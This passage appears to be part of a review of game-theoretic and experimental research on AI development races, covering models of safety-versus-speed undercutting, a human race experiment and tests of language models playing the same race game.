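| Values of u that developers can choose | Where the population spends nearly all its time | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | everyone fully safe | 50 |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | everyone unsafe in half of steps | 34 |
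| 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 | everyone fully unsafe | 7.5 |

With three safety levels, the half-safe strategy is risk-dominant over both of the others. The step from half-safe to fully unsafe is too large to benefit a developer who takes it. With eleven levels, the steps are small enough that each newcomer gains by being slightly less safe than the developers around it, but the series of changes lowers the developers' payoff from 50 to 7.5.

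A fully unsafe population can recover only by jumping to a much safer strategy. Smaller improvements fail because fully unsafe play is risk-dominant over any strategy that is unsafe in more than about 75% of steps. Much safer strategies are risk-dominant over fully unsafe play, but they are at a disadvantage while rare. A lone safe developer is slower than everyone else and wins nothing, and fully safe developers earn more than the rest only once there are about 19 of them. The chance that a lone one takes over is about 0.007%. With eleven safety levels, it takes some 60,000 random experiments on average before a much safer strategy takes over, and undercutting then returns the population to fully unsafe play within about 100 more. The population is therefore fully unsafe about 99.8% of the time.

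Weaker selection makes this result less extreme, but safety still does not prevail. When selection is weak, the condition that Antal and colleagues derived for many strategies also applies here. If developers can choose any u between 0 and 1, the most common strategy at p_r = 0.9 is to be unsafe in 61% to 64% of steps, depending on the mutation rate. When mutations are rare, full safety is the least common strategy.

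More competitors make undercutting easier. In races among N developers, the 3 in the condition becomes N·H_N, which is 5.5 for three competitors and 11.4 for five. With five, fully unsafe play is risk-dominant over every safer level at p_r = 0.9, so even the leap back to a safer level no longer has an advantage.

### When the faster developer can lose

Undercutting works because even the smallest lead guarantees a win. The 2018 forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* attributes the race to the bottom to this discontinuity in the payoffs, where an infinitesimal increase in risk produces a finite increase in the chance of winning. In practice, a slightly slower developer may well finish first through luck.

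Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace the cliff with a smooth curve. Applied to the present race, their logistic formula would give a developer with unsafe fraction u a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−m(u − u′)))

of beating a rival with unsafe fraction u′. The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows the faster developer becomes certain to win.

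Suppose one of two equally safe developers now raises its u by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises from 1/2 by mε/4, which is a relative gain of mε/2. The value of winning changes by v′(u)·ε, where v′ is the slope of v, so the relative loss is −ε·v′(u)/v(u). Putting both into the risk-dominance condition shows that the less safe strategy is risk-dominant when the gain exceeds the loss:

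m/2 > −v′(u)/v(u).

In the example, the right-hand side rises from 0.4 at full safety to 8.7 at fully unsafe play, because each further cut in safety destroys a larger share of what the winner has left. Small cuts stop being beneficial at the point where the two sides are equal.

| Decisiveness, m | Chance that a fully unsafe developer beats a fully safe one | Chance of winning with a u that is higher by 0.1 | Unsafe share of steps at which small cuts stop | Payoff compared with full safety |
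|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 69% | 52% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 55% | 40% | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 60% | 69% | 51% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 65% | 81% | 38% |

The levels in the fourth column are also risk-dominant over all others, so neither small nor large changes in safety tend to displace them. Uncertainty can therefore support an intermediate level of safety, even if it matters only in close races. At m = 6, a fully unsafe developer almost never loses to a fully safe one, yet undercutting still stops before developers become fully unsafe. When m is above about 7, full safety becomes risk-dominant over the level where small cuts stop, and the cycle can start again. When m is above about 17, small cuts continue until u = 1.

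Full safety is much harder to obtain, because it requires m to be at most 0.8. At m = 0.8, a developer who skips every precaution wins only 69% of races against one who skips none. Comparing only AS and AU would not show this dependence on m, since AS is risk-dominant over AU at every value of m when p_r = 0.9.

The forum post derives a more general condition for a developer who weighs the outcomes in advance. Moving resources from safety to speed benefits the developer only if the relative fall in the chance of a good outcome, divided by the relative rise in the chance of winning, is smaller than the share of value the developer would lose if its rival won. In the evolutionary race, the loser gets nothing, so that share is 1 and the condition reduces to the one above. The share is small for a developer who would be almost as content with a rival's success, so that developer has far less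 reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

### Developers who choose by foresight

Developers in an evolutionary model copy whoever is doing better. In most economic models of the race, they instead choose the level of safety that is best for them, given what they expect their rivals to do. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer gains by changing only their own choice.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out an early model in which safety is a matter of degree. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety always wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity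 between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, lowering safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e times the safety level. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when

safety = µ/(e·n),

and teams choose full safety if this is 1 or more. A tiny lead still wins for certain in this model, but no team can tell whether a small cut will give it the lead. If µ is close to 0, all teams are about equally capable, and the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. The evolutionary race also has equally capable developers, so it is closest to this case.

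Disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take larger risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. This is just low enough that the second team would not gain by taking a larger risk to overtake it. The next table gives the probability of disaster under these formulas when enmity is at its maximum of 1.

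| Teams | Range of capability, µ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

Armstrong and colleagues derived the formulas algebraically, keeping only first-order effects and assuming that all teams follow the same rule. They suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium through a ratchet, with each team cutting safety a little in response to the others. This is a form of undercutting, except that differences in capability can stop it before safety reaches its minimum.

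Emery-Xu and colleagues generalise this model for two states, using the logistic formula for who wins. As decisiveness, m, approaches infinity, they recover the earlier results. As it approaches 0, both states choose full safety. If the two states know they are equally capable, the equilibrium safety level is 2/(ηm) or 1, whichever is smaller, where η is enmity. With η = 0.9, safety is complete up to m = 2.2, then falls to 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.22 at m = 10. When η = 1, relative gain and loss balance as they do in the evolutionary race, so small cuts in safety should stop at the same level whether players copy others or look ahead.

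They prove that risk always rises with decisiveness, unless the risk is zero, when states know only their own capability or no capabilities at all. For public capabilities, they prove only that risk is higher in the limit of extreme decisiveness than in the limit of none, and they calculate the values between numerically. In their main example, publishing capabilities reduces risk when decisiveness, m, is below about 6 and increases it above that. This qualifies the earlier warning about information, because a laggard who knows that the gap is wide gives up, and the danger from close rivals outweighs this benefit only in a decisive race. They say that decisiveness is difficult to quantify, so a regulator cannot yet use the model to determine whether the AI industry is above or below 6.

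### More rivals, and rivals who respond

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn give each firm a limited stock of resources to divide between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach artificial general intelligence first, and safety makes a catastrophe less likely if it does. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed, so the technology arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

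The main condition in this theoretical model is a critical market size. Firms in a market below this size can expect to gain from achieving the technology, while firms in a larger market race even though its expected value is negative. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up development, but its effect on the danger reverses at the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make development safer, so a limit on computing power could backfire in a concentrated industry.

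The effect of extra rivals varies between models. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), all players choose the same level of dangerous activity, and only the most reckless player determines whether a level is an equilibrium. The danger arises with two competitors, but further competitors reduce recklessness. Armstrong and colleagues also find an exception when teams know only their own capability and µ is 10. Their formulas then give a risk of 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win against more rivals. Extra competitors don't reduce the risk in the early regime of evolutionary races with N competitors, where developers are equally capable and the fastest always wins.

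Foresight also lets a single cautious developer influence its rivals. When one developer slows down in the early evolutionary race, it loses the prize and nobody copies it. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to slower, safer development leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can benefit. The rivals see less need to hurry, so they can spend more on avoiding a disaster that would also harm them.

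Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies this response. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Developing them sooner improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have. In the main scenario, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A rule governing this share at all three laboratories would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. If only one laboratory followed the rule, its rivals would slow down only partly, and the risk would fall much less.

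Gan proves that competition and shared risk each push laboratories to go faster, and computes the size of each effect. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if the contest is the first of the two effects removed, or 65% averaged over both orders of removal. These figures depend heavily on the scenario, because Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research and sets the sensitivity of the contest to produce that share. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but does not show that real laboratories behave this way.

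Whether a rival responds to restraint also depends on how soon it finds out. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each stop developing permanently. The danger ends only when both have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, development cannot pass the point where a firm would stop even if it expected its rival's technology to stay frozen. If firms learn very slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, because stopping first gives up profit without stopping the rival. Faster monitoring prevents endless racing under the paper's conditions, but each firm is still tempted to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped.

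### When unsafe products cost their makers money

Competition can also raise investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows this with a model that has no race. One company supplies a language model to several firms, which use it to make competing products. Unsafe outputs, such as unqualified legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot, cost these firms money in proportion to their sales. Both the supplier and the firms can pay for more safety training, and the number of accidents falls smoothly as training data grows.

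If A measures how strongly a firm's profit depends on its costs, b the cost of accidents before extra training, λ the price of a unit of safety data, and β how quickly accidents fall with more data (not the selection intensity here), each firm raises the total safety training of its model to at least

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Competition makes A larger than it would be if the firms maximised their joint profit, because a firm with lower costs also takes customers from its rivals. With three firms, β = 1 and a substitutability of 0.5 (halfway to perfect substitutes), the formula gives a safety level about 29% above the level that maximises joint profit. Each additional firm widens this gap but also reduces profits, so the safety level falls. The supplier may invest too little, because bargaining over fees leaves it with only part of the benefit of its safety work.

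Tsoy proves these results using a first-order approximation, which requires that accident costs be small and that the language model not let one firm drive out the others. Tsoy's model covers errors that customers or regulators notice and punish while the product is on sale, and excludes catastrophic risks. Under these conditions, a firm that is slightly safer than its rivals has slightly lower costs and a slightly larger market, whereas in the early race a developer that is slightly safer than its rival loses everything.

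## Do people and language models race as the models predict?

The models so far assume a rule by which developers choose, such as copying a more successful rival or working out the best reply. Two studies from the summer of 2026 recorded actual choices instead. In the first, people raced against each other for money, and in the second, language models played the same game.

### The race as an experiment

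Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the first study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited participants online, paired them at random and asked each to act for a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choice, earnings and progress. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half.

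Two safe players earned 1 unit each in a round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. When the choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. These are the payoffs of the original race with b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no chance of detection, so Unsafe always earned more within each round.

The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

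These rules give the total payoffs for Always Safe (AS) and Always Unsafe (AU) directly. Two AS players each get half the prize plus 9 units from the rounds, for a total of 59. An AS player gets 5.4 against AU. An AU player gets 121.6(1 − p_r) against AS and 68(1 − p_r) against another AU player, where p_r is the maximum risk.

| Test | Condition | Threshold on p_r |
|---|---|---|
| Two safe players earn more than two unsafe ones | 59 > 68(1 − p_r) | 0.13 |
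| All-safe resists a lone unsafe player | 59 > 121.6(1 − p_r) | 0.51 |
| Safe play is risk-dominant | 64.4 > 189.6(1 − p_r) | 0.66 |
| All-unsafe no longer resists a lone safe player | 5.4 > 68(1 − p_r) | 0.92 |

The instructions wrongly gave the average length of the race as 10 rounds instead of nine, but using 10 in the calculation changes these thresholds by only about 0.01.

The risk-dominance threshold is lower than the early race's 0.78, although the speed advantage is the same. In the earlier model, unsafe developers finish sooner, which raises their payoff per round. In the experiment, chance alone decides when the race ends, so speed affects who wins but not how long the race lasts. If only the prize counted, the threshold would be 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, at any speed above 1.

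The three levels of risk fall in different parts of the table. At 10%, two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones, and Unsafe is the better strategy against either opponent. At 60%, two safe players would earn more than twice as much as two unsafe ones, and safe play would persist once established, but unsafe play is risk-dominant. At 90%, safe play is risk-dominant, and AS would start to spread if only 3% of players used it. With strong selection and rare mutations, a population of AS and AU players should therefore be almost entirely unsafe at 10% and 60%, and almost entirely safe at 90%.

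### What the participants did

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time at 10% risk and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90% risk. These figures come from the 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, that people would play more safely at 90% risk than at 60% and that their attitudes to risk would predict how often they chose Unsafe. They measured those attitudes before the race by having each participant choose one of six coin-flip gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe play was more common at 90% risk than at 60%, though by less than one percentage point, and the choice of gamble did not predict behaviour in the race.

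The researchers added the 10% risk group later, after seeing that participants did not behave as the original model predicted. A direct comparison of participants' averages shows significantly more unsafe play in this group than in either of the others. However, that comparison treats two opponents as independent observations even though they reacted to each other. The groups also differed in nationality, with about 69% of the 10% group coming from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The regressions that allow for pairing and adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk show no significant differences between the groups. It is therefore uncertain whether the level of risk affected behaviour.

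Fernández Domingos and Han drew their main findings from exploratory analyses that they had not planned in advance. The clearest finding is that people tended to follow their opponent. The odds of choosing Unsafe were between 1.8 and 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one, depending on the regression. A player who chose Unsafe half the time after a safe move would therefore choose it between 65% and 70% of the time after an unsafe one. A player who strictly copied the opponent would go from 0% to 100%, so people reciprocated much less strongly than the Conditionally Safe (CS) strategy does. People who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

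The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe play, depends on what the player did last. In the most detailed regression, if both players have just been safe, each step a player falls behind raises their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. For a player who has just been unsafe, each step ahead raises the odds by an estimated 20% or so. In a simpler regression that does not separate these cases, players who are ahead show a weak tendency to be less safe. Some of this arises because people who often choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so. The data are consistent with careful players giving up on safety once a rival overtakes them, but they do not show that being behind makes everyone less safe.

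The study's two kinds of regression give different results for the player's own last move. In the main regressions, it has no clear effect. In the mixed-effects model, which was part of the registered plan, it is the strongest predictor. After a safe move by the opponent, a player who has just chosen Unsafe has about 46% lower odds of choosing Unsafe next than a player who has just chosen Safe. The estimated effect of the opponent's last move is less than half as large in this model as in the most detailed main regression, and is not quite statistically significant.

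A likely reason is that the mixed-effects model gives each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe play. In a pair that is often unsafe, one player's last move helps predict the other's next move even if neither is reacting to the other, and a regression without separate baselines can make this look like a response. If so, people copied their opponents less than the main regressions suggest. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their estimates are associations, not causal effects.

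### A player who opens unsafe and then copies

Many participants chose Unsafe in the first round and then reacted to their opponent. To represent them, Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth strategy, Conditionally Antisocial Safe (CAS), which opens with Unsafe and then copies the opponent's last move. They estimated the payoffs of the copying strategies by simulating 10,000 races per pairing, but the rules are simple enough that these payoffs can be calculated exactly. The table shows the average total payoff to the strategy on the left when the maximum risk is 90%.

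| Own strategy | Against AS | Against AU | Against CS | Against CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS | 59 | 5.4 | 59 | 8.6 |
| AU | 12.2 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| CS | 59 | 16.6 | 59 | 22.4 |
| CAS | 97.4 | 6.8 | 46.6 | 6.8 |

Always Safe (AS) is not an equilibrium at any of the game's three risk levels. A CAS player who meets an AS player gains half a step in the first round, then copies the AS player's safe moves and wins the whole prize by that half step. Because it was unsafe only once, its setback risk is about 12% even when the maximum is 90%. It therefore earns 97.4, whereas an AS player in its place would earn 59. The same undercutting arises when developers can choose their level of safety by degrees.

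CS is much harder to exploit. CAS opens with Unsafe while CS plays Safe. In the second round, each copies the other's first move, and they keep alternating. They tie if the race lasts an even number of rounds, and CAS wins if the number is odd. At 90% risk, CAS earns only 46.6 against CS, less than the 59 a CS player earns against another CS player, and CS is the only equilibrium.

AU is not also an equilibrium at 90% because the loser of a race runs no risk. A CS player who meets an AU player stays half a step behind for the whole race, so it loses and keeps the 16.6 it earned along the way. Two AU players tie, face the full risk and expect 6.8 each. If losers ran the same risk as winners, CS would earn about 3.3 against AU, and unsafe play would be an equilibrium at 90% too. The original payoff matrix for the race also exempted CS from the risk of its own retaliation, but the experiment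 makes the exemption an explicit rule.

At 10% and 60% risk, the equilibria are AU and CAS. Both lead to the same behaviour, because two CAS players open with an unsafe move and then copy each other, so they are unsafe throughout. The 60% group is close to a boundary, since CS becomes risk-dominant over CAS above 63% risk under the large-population condition. At 60% risk, a CAS player earns 27.2 against another CAS player, and a CS player earns 26.6 against a CAS player.

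With 100 players and strong selection (β = 2), the four-strategy model predicts 99% unsafe play at 10% risk, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. The additional strategies change which kind of safe player prevails, but AS and AU alone would give the same sharp drop in unsafe play between 60% and 90% risk. Participants' unsafe play did not drop sharply between those two risk levels.

### How much can a fitted model show?

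To bring the model closer to the data, Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for much more noise. They set the mutation rate μ at 0.05, so one update in 20 is a random experiment, and found the best fit at β = 0.01. At β = 2, a player almost always copies someone who has earned 5 units more, whereas at β = 0.01, the probability of copying someone who has earned 40 units more is only 0.60. The fitted model reproduces the direction of the change, with less unsafe play at the highest risk.

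Noise would have improved the fit whether or not the model was right. Without selection, all four strategies are equally common on average. AU does the opposite of AS, and CAS opens with the opposite move to CS, so exactly half of all moves are unsafe at every level of risk. As β falls, the predictions for 10% and 60% risk drop from almost 100% towards 50%, and the prediction for 90% risk rises from 2% towards 50%. The observed rates of 64%, 56% and 56% are close to 50%.

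At 90% risk, adding noise to the model cannot make it match the participants' average. Weak selection still favours safer play, so the model's average rate of unsafe play should stay below 50%, while the participants' average was 56%. Fernández Domingos and Han compare the model with median rates instead of averages and claim agreement only on the direction of the treatment effect.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, describe the same problem in an influential model of how people divide money. In the ultimatum game, selection pushes both the offers and the smallest acceptable offers towards zero, but people in experiments offer far more and reject low offers. A model with weak selection can match the experimental averages. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that without selection both averages would be one half, because that is the middle of the range of possible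 offers. Any average between zero and one half can therefore be produced by choosing the strength of selection, β, so a match is little evidence of what selection does. They found that weakening selection worsened the match with other features of the data, such as the variation within a population.

The race model had a lot of freedom for so few observations. It has two adjustable parameters and a strategy that Fernández Domingos and Han added after seeing how participants behaved. The data consist of three rates, two of them almost equal. A model that predicted 58% unsafe play at every level of risk would be within six percentage points of each rate.

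Comparing whole distributions is a harder test than comparing averages. In *Generosity motivated by acceptance* (2015), Zisis, Di Guida and colleagues fitted a similar model to games in which one player decides how much of 10 units to give another. In some versions, the receiver could see what the giver had done before and refuse to play. The model matched the average gifts over a wide range of parameters but predicted a much broader spread of individual behaviour than people showed, including many gifts of more than half the money. Zisis and colleagues got a closer match only after modelling how givers anticipate being refused.

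More encouragingly, the range of β that fitted average gifts in their study's basic game also fitted those in the games with refusals, so a value from one experiment helped to predict the results of another. One could test the race data similarly by choosing β and μ using two levels of risk and then predicting the results at the third. But the results at 60% and 90% differ so little that a successful prediction would be more convincing in a new experiment where the formulas imply a large change.

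Even if the model predicted the averages correctly, the experiment would not test the copying rule. Each participant played one race against one opponent. Nobody saw how well other pairs were doing or could copy a more successful player's strategy, so β and μ correspond to no process in the experiment. The fitted values describe an imaginary population whose average behaviour resembles that of the participants, and there is no reason to use them for AI companies. Traulsen and Glynatsi (2023), in *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory*, note that people are known to update their strategies quite differently from the way the usual models assume. They advise against comparing an experiment with a simulation by average behaviour alone, without the underlying dynamics.

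To test the dynamics, an experiment would have to let participants play many races against changing opponents and see what others earned. Researchers could then estimate how often people switch to a more successful strategy and use that estimate to predict the long-run rate of unsafe play instead of fitting it.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026) runs races between language models under the rules of the human experiment. Its main comparison covers seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, most of them small. Each model played against copies of itself and could see the state of the race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73% to 83% for Google's three Gemini models.

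The next table compares the rates for five of these language models with the human averages and the strong-selection prediction. Each language model's rate is based on ten races.

| Players | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-strategy model, strong selection | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Human participants | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
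| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, but none came near the predicted 2%. The two OpenAI models hardly responded to risk.

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to the level of risk. It was unsafe on nearly every move at 10% risk and on almost none at 90%. Its overall unsafe rate was 33%, so if its races were split evenly among the three risk levels, it was also almost always safe at 60%, where the evolutionary model predicts nearly universal unsafe play. It therefore switched somewhere between 10% and 60%. That range includes 13%, the threshold above which two safe players earn more than two unsafe ones. This threshold may be the relevant one for a model playing against itself, since two copies with the same instructions tend to choose alike, but the results do not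 show whether Opus 5 reasoned this way.

The researchers do not regard the mismatch with the evolutionary model as a failed test of equilibrium. The evolutionary model predicts how common each strategy becomes in a population under selection and mutation, whereas the experiment records the decisions of a language model following a prompt, with no selection. The same objection applies to the human experiment, which had no selection either.

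Players with similar averages can also behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano's overall rate was close to the human one, but in a statistical model trained to predict each next move, the opponent's last move supplied 7% of the predictive weight for GPT-5.4-nano, compared with 48% for people. A clustering program found eleven common patterns of play, but 13% of the players' records fitted none of them, including about half of GPT-5.4-nano's. All eleven patterns occurred among the human participants, while nearly all of each Claude model's races fell into two. Some of this difference is to be expected, because the human data came from 340 people, while each model's data came from repeated runs of a single system.

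Understanding the game was also a problem. The researchers tested this in detail on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time, and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. When they gave it a card listing the immediate consequences of each choice, its rate of unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%, although the rules had not changed. These results do not show how well the seven larger or newer models understood the race.

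The researchers also gave Qwen eight stories for the same game, with the letters P and Q replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe". Qwen never played unsafe when the story was about technology, at any level of risk, but did so up to about 33% of the time in other stories. These differences appeared only when P stood for the safe option and disappeared when the letters were swapped. Qwen also failed the comprehension test for this version, so the researchers treat its moves as responses to wording rather than informed choices about risk.

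Instructions about character had even larger effects. Telling a language model to act for a risk-seeking executive rather than a risk-averse one raised unsafe play by between 51 and 98 percentage points. Among people, measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference. A developer's instructions to its model could therefore matter far more than the payoffs that evolutionary models analyse.

The researchers also ran races among three, four and five copies of the two small OpenAI models. If only the prize counted, the risk-dominance threshold under these rules would be 0.82 with three players, 0.88 with four and 0.91 with five, so at 90% risk unsafe play should prevail only with five players. At that risk, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 13% of the time with three players, 29% with four and 24% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 82% and 85%. Neither model shows the predicted jump, but each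 figure again comes from only ten races, and adding players also changed the payoffs per round and the length of the prompt.
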